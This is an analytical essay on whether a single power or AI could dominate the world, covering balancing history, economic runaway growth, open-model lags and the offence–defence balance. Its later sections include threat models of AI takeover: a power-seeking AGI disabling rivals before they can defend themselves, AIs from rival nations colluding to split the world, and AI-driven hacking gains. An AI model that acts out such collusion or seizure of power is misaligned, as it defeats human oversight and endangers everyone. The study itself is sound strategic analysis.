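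Greek history includes both a success and a failure of uniting against a stronger power. About thirty city-states united against the Persian invasion of 480 BC and won, although Thebes sided with Persia and Argos stayed neutral. Nearly three centuries later, Athens, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon in 197 BC, and about fifty years later it controlled Greece. In East Asia, states often did not unite against the strongest power. For long periods Korea and Vietnam acknowledged China's higher rank, and they stood to gain trade and a shared culture by doing so.

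A weaker version of the theory may be consistent with these cases. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, discusses the view that pressure from other states limits a leader's options but doesn't determine which one the leader chooses. Balancing would then be one common response among several, and states could not always rely on it for safety.

The cases are less discouraging about whether domination lasts. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth count a system as dominated when one power controls most of it, so a dominant power could still have independent neighbours. The Roman Empire, for example, bordered the Parthian Empire and the German tribes. Assyria fell when Babylonia, which it had often controlled, joined the Medes from beyond Assyria's eastern border and destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BC. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that new powers from the edges of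 the European system, above all Russia and the United States, also saved the balance of power there. A hegemon that ruled the whole Earth would have no neighbours or newcomers to oppose it.

### Qin's conquest of the Warring States

Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares Europe from 1495 to 1815 with the Chinese states from 656 to 221 BC. For about three centuries the Chinese states behaved largely as Waltz would predict. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, Jin checked it again in 632 BC, and several later bids for dominance also failed.

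Qin, in the far west, was weaker than the other great powers until it began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Officials chosen on merit replaced the nobility and governed down to individual households. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those 51.

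Allies came to the aid of Qin's victim in only 8 of the 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but did not stop its rise. The six other great powers fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, which often let Qin seize land while its victim's army was busy elsewhere. These powers also had trouble seeing which state to fear. Qi was the leading power for much of this time, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. This was balancing in the usual sense, but it removed the state best able to match Qin.

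Qin also used promises and bribes to break up its rivals' alliances. In 312 BC its king promised Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) for abandoning an alliance with Qi. Chu agreed but received only 6 li. In 247 BC an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. By then Qin held about half the system's territory. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the remaining six states one at a time.

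Heavy taxes and forced labour soon provoked rebellions, and Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BC. But the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire with the administration that Qin had created, and the old system of independent states did not return.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

Europe came close to the same result. Revolutionary France conscripted its citizens, reformed its taxes and promoted people by merit, much as Qin had done. Between 1792 and 1815 its enemies formed seven coalitions, and France defeated the first five. Many governments left the fighting to others or joined the winner. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 until 1806, when Napoleon defeated it within weeks. Russia allied with him in 1807. Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812.

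That invasion destroyed most of an army of roughly 600,000 men. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria followed in August. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. These terms addressed the collective action problem by barring any member from leaving the rest to finish the war. The allies entered Paris the same month.

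The coalitions against Napoleon count as a success for balancing, but they won only after two decades of failure and a disaster he brought on himself. Hui notes that some critics consider the balancing against him very weak, though she thinks it was much stronger than in ancient China because Britain was determined to stop him. France's sudden transformation also made it an obvious threat to everyone, whereas Qin had improved on familiar methods and did not look especially dangerous for decades. Qin could also turn a conquered state's existing administration into a new province, while Napoleon found less administration to take over.

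Hui also doubts that balancing explains why nobody conquered Europe earlier. The French and Habsburg monarchies relied on expensive mercenaries, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. They were often close to bankruptcy and could rarely hold what they won. If she is right, some of the evidence behind Waltz's theory shows only that Europe's would-be conquerors were badly organised. A state whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems would not have these weaknesses.

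### When the lead is already too large

The size of the leader's advantage also affects whether others resist. In the example above, B and C can stop A without D. If A had 48 and the others had 20, 17 and 15, all three would have to fight, and if any one dropped out, the other two would lose. If A had 55, no alliance could stop it, and each of the others would do better to seek good terms with A.

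William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argues that other states would have too much to lose by opposing the United States, because no earlier leading state in modern times had been so far ahead in military, economic and technological strength at once. Waltz and others had expected new powers to rise against the United States soon after the Soviet collapse. Wohlforth thought geography also protected it, because its possible challengers were close together in Europe and Asia, and if one of them armed heavily, its neighbours would be alarmed before the Americans were. He also thought alliances were a poor substitute for a state's own strength, since their members have to agree before they can act.

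For years other governments mostly complained. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that France's entire foreign policy aimed to create a world of several powers, but France remained allied with the United States. Some scholars called such diplomatic resistance "soft balancing". Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that it was ordinary diplomatic friction, and that scholars who called it balancing were saving the theory by changing what it predicted.

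Wohlforth's argument has held up better as an account of alliances than as a forecast of lasting dominance. At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about a ninth the size of America's in 1999 to about two-thirds by the mid-2020s. It achieved most of this growth through trade and investment, which the United States encouraged for many years. A lead large enough to discourage opposition can still shrink if other countries are able to grow faster.

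### Whether political units keep merging

Even if balancing works in most centuries, it could fail in the long run if states that merge seldom separate again. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1978 that competition had reduced the number of independent political units from hundreds of thousands in 1000 BC to fewer than 200, and he projected a single world state around AD 2300. Taagepera extrapolated a date about 1,700 years later, and by his count the number of effective states also rose after 1925. Because these projections differ so much despite drawing on broadly similar evidence, they are a weak basis for expecting any particular date.

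Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares the human trend toward larger groups with the history of life, in which single cells came before many-celled organisms, which came before ant colonies and wolf packs. He also gives the simplest objection, that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even if one did, it might not last. But he warns against looking only at today's candidates. In AD 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed Islam, which did not yet exist.

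In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that people's demand for recognition as equals will eventually produce a world state. As weapons become more destructive, he argues, conflict does more harm to groups that refuse one another this recognition, so they join larger communities until one state includes everyone. Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that leaders and peoples can choose differently, so no outcome is inevitable. Wendt also argues that a world empire formed by conquest would be unstable because its subjects would go on demanding recognition. This assumes that the subjects could resist, which AI might make nearly impossible.

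### Whether AI systems would balance one another

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge expects coalitions of AIs to stop any one of them from dominating. He compares the contest with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which land brings the people, science and armies needed to take more land. The leading player tends to snowball to victory against computer opponents. Human opponents see this coming and unite against the leader, usually forming two alliances of almost equal strength. AIs that appeared at about the same time might do likewise, since the first AI could beat any one of the others but not several together. He thinks this arrangement could last indefinitely if growth eventually slowed for all of them.

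The argument depends on the leader having only a small head start. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, an AI would have to double its abilities several times before its nearest rival caught up. Millidge doubts that this will happen in a close race. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, and obtaining more chips and electricity takes months or years. The lead among AI models has recently changed about every seven weeks, which is consistent with his view, although a developer's unreleased models could put it further ahead than its released ones suggest. He regards confident predictions on the subject as foolhardy.

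Coalitions also form more easily in games than they did in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly want to win, as Millidge acknowledges, while past rulers communicated slowly and cared about other things. He still considers the games a fair model of competing AIs, but suggests in a footnote that AIs that cared more about resources than rank might prefer to divide the resources by agreement.

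A fast-growing leader could also outgrow the coalition before it formed. In the four-state example, A starts with 40 against its rivals' combined 60. If A doubles its strength every year and they double theirs every two years, A overtakes the three combined after about 14 months. If the doubling times are one month and two months instead, it takes about five weeks. AI negotiators might agree on an alliance within hours, but their governments would still have to trust it and move weapons into place.

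For balancing to work, Millidge's rivals must also have different aims. If A and C relied on copies of the same model, or on models whose training had given them similar goals, the models might side with each other, 60 against 40. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* recounts one possible outcome in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading American AI merges with its Chinese rival and the two split the world between them. A government might then think it was balancing against a foreign power while its own AI was working with the other side.

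Better ways of making binding promises could help either a coalition or the would-be hegemon. Assadi identifies two reasons why even rational rivals fail to reach agreements: they cannot fully reveal their strength without losing an advantage, and nobody can force them to keep their word. He suggests that future technology may ease both problems. Allies could then guarantee that none of them would make a separate peace, but A could also guarantee D a share of the spoils and its safety afterwards. Chu never got the 600 li of land that Qin had promised because nobody could make Qin hand it over. If a would-be hegemon's promises were enforceable, the members that a coalition needed would have much less reason to refuse its offers.

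## Whether one power could outgrow all the others

An alliance can stop a would-be hegemon only if its members are stronger together than the hegemon and act in time. A power that grew much faster than everyone else could become stronger than all of them combined before they acted, without attacking anyone. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes as enough of a lead for "complete world domination". A government with such a lead might choose to leave other countries alone, but they would depend on its restraint.

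A country could gain this advantage militarily, with weapons that can disarm or defeat every rival, or economically, by producing so much of the world's output that rivals no longer matter. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the economic route. This route requires no aggression and breaks no international norms, so rivals may have no obvious moment to resist. The paper sets aside whether they would go to war to prevent it.

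### Growth that speeds up with size

The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both keep doubling every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large in a century, because equal exponential growth doesn't change anyone's share.

AGI might speed up economic growth. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI systems and robots did the work, output could also buy more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. Davidson argues that the growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which would favour whoever was larger at the start.

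In a simple version of this model, the amount an economy adds each period is proportional to the square of its output *Y*. If the constant is *k*, its growth rate is *kY*, and an economy that starts at *Y0* reaches *Y0*/(1 − *kY0t*) after *t* periods. With *k* = 0.1, economies that start at 2 and 1 develop as follows:

| Periods | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
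| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The larger economy starts out growing 20 percent a period and the smaller one 10 percent. By the fourth period they are growing 100 percent and 17 percent. Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite at the fifth period, which is impossible, so some shortage would slow its growth first. The model matters only if the gap between the economies becomes overwhelming before the slowdown.

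The result also depends on how strongly size speeds up growth. If the amount added were proportional to *Y* to the power 1.5 instead of 2, the larger economy would need ten periods instead of four to reach about 85 percent of the total. Output would have to double every couple of years or faster for a country to outgrow the rest within a reasonable time. Davidson thinks mature technology might allow doublings within weeks, but he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, there is no reason to expect the leader's share to rise in this way.

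### Trade and physical bottlenecks

The example treats each economy as closed. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single larger economy, so the relevant size is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with partners.

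Davidson thinks one country could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from 25 percent to about 70 percent. Applying the eightfold rise to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one-third to eight-thirds, gives roughly his figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

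A leader that stopped trading would lose the goods it cannot make. For example, no country can produce advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to recreate ASML's knowledge of the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden split that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, leaving their shares of world output unchanged. He thinks a leader might accept this, or decouple gradually, because a fast-growing economy would soon recover. But in the worked example, cutting both economies to a third delays the larger one's runaway growth from the fifth period to the fifteenth. His argument is strongest if growth is already very fast when the split comes.

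Factories, mines and power stations also take time to build. Davidson considers the extreme case of a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. To outgrow the world, it would need more physical capital than everyone else, who together have about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he expected the first doublings after AGI to take about a year each. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, and rivals would probably have comparable AI long before then. He later judged the case more plausible, because better software might greatly improve AI before the company began building, but he still thinks it unlikely.

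Other countries can use these bottlenecks to resist, by withholding minerals and components or selling them to the leader's closest competitor. ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company and wait a few months for the second-place company to catch up. Governments could also attack the leader's data centres or threaten war. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Economic growth would overcome that obstacle only if it also funded a way to disarm them.

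A bloc that set out to outgrow everyone else might also alarm its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson answers that a common ideology could hold the bloc together, or AI could make its members' commitments binding. If the bloc were one country, its government could stop any part from breaking away.

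### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to invent things, while those behind it can copy, which is partly why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Buyers can take a robot or a phone apart, and AI developers can train a model on the answers of a better one. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and this made similar systems much easier to build.

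The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Suppose American AI could design excellent robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies could earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build the robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots there, and the German government could tax the proceeds. If several American companies competed for the business, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains.

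Davidson therefore concludes that, to outgrow the others, the leader's government would have to stop profitable exports and accept lower output for a while in return for a larger share of world output later. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. A small group that had seized power and could run the country through obedient AI systems might do it. So might a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

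Vitalik Buterin has a similar worry, based on a more general argument about size. If an organisation with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead keeps growing. He thinks two forces used to prevent this. Large organisations became hard to manage, a limit that AI may weaken, and ideas spread as workers changed jobs and competitors copied products. The internet now spreads ideas faster than ever, but in his view control spreads less, because companies can sell the use of a product without handing over the means to make or change it. Someone who bought a loom in 1850 could take it apart, but a customer of a closed AI model sends questions to the seller's computers, and the seller can change the model or cut off access.

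Buterin's distinction weakens the German example. The robots might be in Germany but run on software that an American company controls, so Germany could grow rich from them and still be unable to resist the supplier. For a plural world to last, other countries would need to be able to keep their systems running, and eventually improve them, without the leader's permission.

Some critics of Davidson's argument expect copying to stop mattering once AI systems replace the leader's human staff. No employee would then know the important secrets, so rivals would have nobody to hire away or recruit as a spy. Imitators might also be too slow. If the leader progressed at 100 times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and most products would be obsolete by the time human engineers had copied them.

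But the followers would have AI as well. Copying a working product should be easier for an AI than inventing one, and companies would still reveal a lot by selling and advertising what they make. So the disagreement is mostly about how good the followers' AI would be when the leader's progress sped up sharply.

### How far behind the followers are

The best current evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot withdraw them after release, so these models spread control as well as ideas. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that they lagged the frontier by four months on average. That lag corresponds to 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had grown slightly from about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

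A newer measurement gives a similar result. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

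Open models trail further in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of two leading Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up, though that may not have continued. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, a later model, was six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests.

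These lags are approximate and leave out unreleased models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, also points out that standard tests run models in simple setups, often without the coding tools developers train them with.

Ideas have spread more evenly than computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If both countries had the same model and used all their AI computing power to run it, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies. So even if models spread freely, the United States would still have much more AI labour.

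The faster output grows, the more a lag matters. Suppose a follower is on the same path as the leader but four months behind. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader is less than 1 percent ahead. If it doubles every year, the leader is 26 percent ahead, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as large. A lag that is harmless now could therefore become decisive if growth speeds up.

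### Efforts to stop the copying

The American government and leading AI companies have begun to block some of this copying. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centres. The leading AI companies are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers. Moonshot has rejected suggestions that it used distillation to achieve its Kimi K3 model's performance.

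The restrictions may already be slowing the followers. Unnamed sources told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. One source said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could end up nine months behind, but does not explain the calculation.

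American policymakers also seem to have no particular lead in mind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and got no clear answer. She infers from American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

These measures meet only part of Davidson's condition, because they target China and American companies still sell AI to most of the world. Restrictions also give the restricted countries a reason to build substitutes, as DeepSeek is doing by adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Still, the measures show that a government may accept lost sales to keep a lead in AI, so it is less safe to assume that AI will keep spreading than the short lags suggest.

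### Sunlight and rockets

Even a very large lead on Earth might not last. Once the leader had made most of the possible discoveries, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up by copying. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than any confined to this planet.

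If countries took space resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would end up with about 60 percent of the solar system. But a country that briefly reached 90 percent could make that share permanent, since copying its inventions would not give others more sunlight. A leader could also increase its share if moving first brought a large advantage, for example if solar collectors close to the Sun could shade those farther out. Davidson leaves open whether such advantages exist.

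International law offers limited protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about whether it lets them own what they extract there. American law has allowed citizens to own resources they extract there since 2015.

Control of launches would probably decide who could take part. In 2024 one American company, SpaceX, carried out about half of the world's orbital launches and lifted, by most estimates, more than four-fifths of the mass that reached orbit. Its rivals have been slow to copy its methods, even though its landings are public. SpaceX first landed the main stage of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and nobody else did so until Blue Origin, also American, in November 2025. That lag of almost ten years is far longer than the few months by which open-weight AI models trail closed ones. If the number of factories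 in space could double every year, a country with a ten-year head start would have about 1,000 times as many as its first follower when that follower began.

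## Attack, defence and the survival of weaker powers

A country far ahead of the rest would still have to defeat them or convince them that it could. The lead it needs depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to take or destroy something compared with protecting it. When defending is easy, a small power can stay independent beside a much larger one. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who remained hunter-gatherers while farmers took most of the good land on the continents, because for a long time the farmers had no ships that could reach them.

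### Jervis's four cases

Even states that would all prefer peace face a security dilemma, because the arms that one buys for its own protection make its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's strength depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether neighbours can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

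| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first | States can usually feel safe, but their arms still worry their neighbours |
| Weapons look different | Peaceful states can arm for defence alone, but conquest may still pay | Aggressors give themselves away by what they buy, and peaceful states have little to fear |

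Jervis placed most of history in the top right box. Europe's leaders before the First World War believed they were in the top left, so they raced to arm and mobilise. They were wrong, since machine guns and barbed wire meant attackers would suffer very heavy losses, and both France and Germany could have protected themselves with strong defences.

Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936, by Churchill's account, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not enter German territory and would rethink their foreign policies. The western fortifications helped Germany threaten its weaker neighbours in central Europe.

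### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and a state can expect to hold out against a rival that spends less than three times as much. They argued that critics exaggerate how hard it is to measure this ratio.

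Three of those critics, James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard, challenged the theory in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), and its defenders replied in the same exchange. According to a book review from Air University Press, Richard Betts and others called the balance a "gross megavariable" that mixes too many things and ignores how strong the states are and what they care about. The review also reports Keir Lieber's objection that sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones remains subjective.

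History partly supports the critics, because the generals of 1914 badly misjudged the balance between attack and defence even with their careers and countries at stake. But large differences are easier to see than small ones, and invading an island is clearly harder than crossing a plain. A weaker power needs a large defensive advantage, because an advantage of 3 to 1 would not protect a country with a hundredth of its rival's resources.

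### How scale changes the balance

A single ratio can also mislead because the balance may shift as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for hackers looking for software flaws. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws. The attacker and defender search at random, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is *A*, the defender's is *D*, and neither exceeds ten, the attacker can expect to find *A* × (10 − *D*)/10 usable flaws.

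When an attacker and a defender each put one unit of effort into searching for flaws, the attacker expects to find 0.9 that the defender has missed, because they rarely find the same one. With five units each, the attacker expects 2.5, and with ten units each, none, because the defender has found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The formula is encouraging for weaker powers, because a defender that has found all ten flaws is safe even against an attacker that spends a hundred times as much. The paper's model of a ground invasion has a similar property. It assumes that attackers need twice the defender's strength to break through at any point, and that only a limited number of troops can usefully fight in one place. A defender with half that number at every point can therefore hold against an army of any size. France had a gap in its defences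 in 1940, because the Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

These models leave out a good deal. Programmers keep adding new flaws, an invader can attack in several waves, and automated search tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The pattern also probably fails for missiles. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, two missiles get through on average when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred are fired at a hundred. Stopping them all would take interceptors packed so densely that they would get in one another's way.

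### A race between an attack and a defence

Time matters as well as money. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that the first power-seeking AGI tries to disable every rival permanently before any of them can protect itself. The next AGI appears after some lag and then needs time to build a defence. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the lag and the building of the defence combined. The time an AGI needs to become capable doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

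Suppose the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3. The defence is ready on day 63, so the attacker wins easily. If the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence still takes 3, the defence is ready on day 18, with 12 days to spare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for uncertainty by treating each time as normally distributed. In the second case the standard deviations are 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, so the 12-day margin has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The attacker wins only if the margin falls more than 2.75 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003, matching the paper's figure. For the first case, the paper gives the attacker a probability of winning close to 1.

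Under this rule, a defence that takes as long to prepare as the attack always comes too late. If rivals had the same four-month lag as open-weight models and needed three days to prepare a defence, they would be safe only from attacks that took more than about four months to prepare. Defenders could escape the rule by preparing before the leader emerged, and the two philosophers suggest giving them this head start with tools that automatically find and fix software flaws.

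A leader that could probably win might still hold back. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If its rivals would punish a failed attack heavily enough to reduce its value to 0, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Having more rivals also lowers the chance of success. An attacker with a 90 percent chance against each of five independent rivals has only a 59 percent chance of beating them all, which is just below the 60 percent threshold, so it would refrain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AGI unsure whether it was in the lead would have more reason to defend itself first.

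The model rules out bargaining, on the grounds that a leader could accept concessions and attack later anyway. It also assumes that every attack either succeeds completely or fails completely, and that every finished defence is permanent. Its inventors took those two assumptions from cybersecurity, but they think a conflict with humanity would look more like conventional war. The model therefore fits hacking better than it fits the conquest of a country.

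### AI and hacking

Software security provides some early evidence on these ideas. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In several hundred attempts, it turned the flaws it had found into a working attack only twice. Defenders seemed to have the advantage, but a month later Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working attacks in the same test.

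Anthropic gave that model first to selected companies that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This is the head start that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. But one American company chose who received the model, and countries that depended on other software had less protection.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading models were getting better at hacking within months. That year's strongest models got much further through its simulated attacks on company networks than their predecessors.

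Such simulations are weak evidence of how often an attack on a well-run network would succeed. They usually have no staff watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also make sure that some route to the goal exists, while a real network may have none, or several that nobody has thought of. The tests can also understate the danger, since a real attacker can spend more money and try thousands of targets until an attack succeeds.

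They also measure only attack, and a patch doesn't protect a defender until it is installed. In 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw two months before the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England. If AI shortens the time between a patch's release and a working attack, slow installation will do more harm than it does now. Countries with old equipment and few engineers would probably suffer most.

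### Missiles, germs and drones

Nuclear weapons have protected weaker powers better than anything else. A small nuclear state needs only a second-strike force, enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 40 missiles and a rival's attack would destroy each one with 90 percent probability, independently of the rest. On average four would survive, and the chance that none would survive is 1.5 percent. If better tracking raised that probability of destruction to 99 percent, the chance that none survived would be 67 percent. The country would need about 420 missiles to bring it back to 1.5 percent.

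AI might make such tracking possible by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or helping sensors detect submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. The weaker side can respond with decoys or more submarines, but it cannot easily prove that these work because, as Assadi points out, demonstrating its second-strike ability might weaken it. One proposed answer is to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can be used to track nuclear forces.

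Jervis noticed that when both sides depend on retaliation for deterrence, a shield over one side's cities threatens the other, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. A strong power that built a reliable missile shield would therefore weaken the deterrents of all smaller nuclear states, even without adding any weapons aimed at them.

Biology currently favours the attacker, mainly because defences take time to develop. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An infection that began with 100 people and doubled every week would reach the whole world in about 26 weeks if nothing slowed it. Governments can avoid this delay by stockpiling air filters, masks and rapid tests. A pathogen would suit an attacker who wanted destruction, but it is a poor weapon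 for conquest because it would spread to the attacker's own people unless they had a vaccine that nobody else could copy.

Cheap drones have helped Ukraine, which has far fewer ships and aircraft than Russia. It used sea drones and missiles to push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia by truck and damaged long-range bombers at several air bases. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so a tool that helps a weaker country survive can also threaten another country's means of nuclear retaliation. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing drone swarms to help attackers at first. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders might gain later if they could fill the air around a target with drones that hover, coordinate and can each stop several attackers.

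### When destruction becomes cheap

The attackers discussed so far have been states or AIs with something to gain. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers weapons so cheap that anyone could use them, and makes the strongest case that plurality itself is dangerous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes". Real nuclear bombs require material that only large organisations can produce, but he imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way for anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

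Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sets out the hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, some capability will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no global authority can solve serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them.

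The more independent actors hold a weapon, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in any year. With nine holders, the number of nuclear-armed states today, the chance that at least one uses it is 0.09 percent a year. With a thousand holders it is about 10 percent, and with ten thousand about 63 percent. Even a handful of great powers could cause a disaster if striking first gave an overwhelming advantage, as in the most dangerous of Jervis's boxes.

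Bostrom considers two main remedies, far more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the policing would mean watching nearly everyone all the time. He acknowledges that both remedies could make a global tyranny more likely. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, since nobody knows whether there is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If there is, a world of many independent powers would have to prevent every misuse without any authority able to do so, and rivalry would make agreement harder.

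### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin proposes building defences faster than weapons. In a November 2023 essay he called this d/acc, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He objects to giving a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use that power wisely. He wants developers to concentrate on open tools that make people hard to harm, such as air filtration, rapid vaccines and more secure software. His model is Switzerland, which he describes as easy to trade with and hard to invade, and he thinks the difficulty of invading it helped its free institutions thrive.

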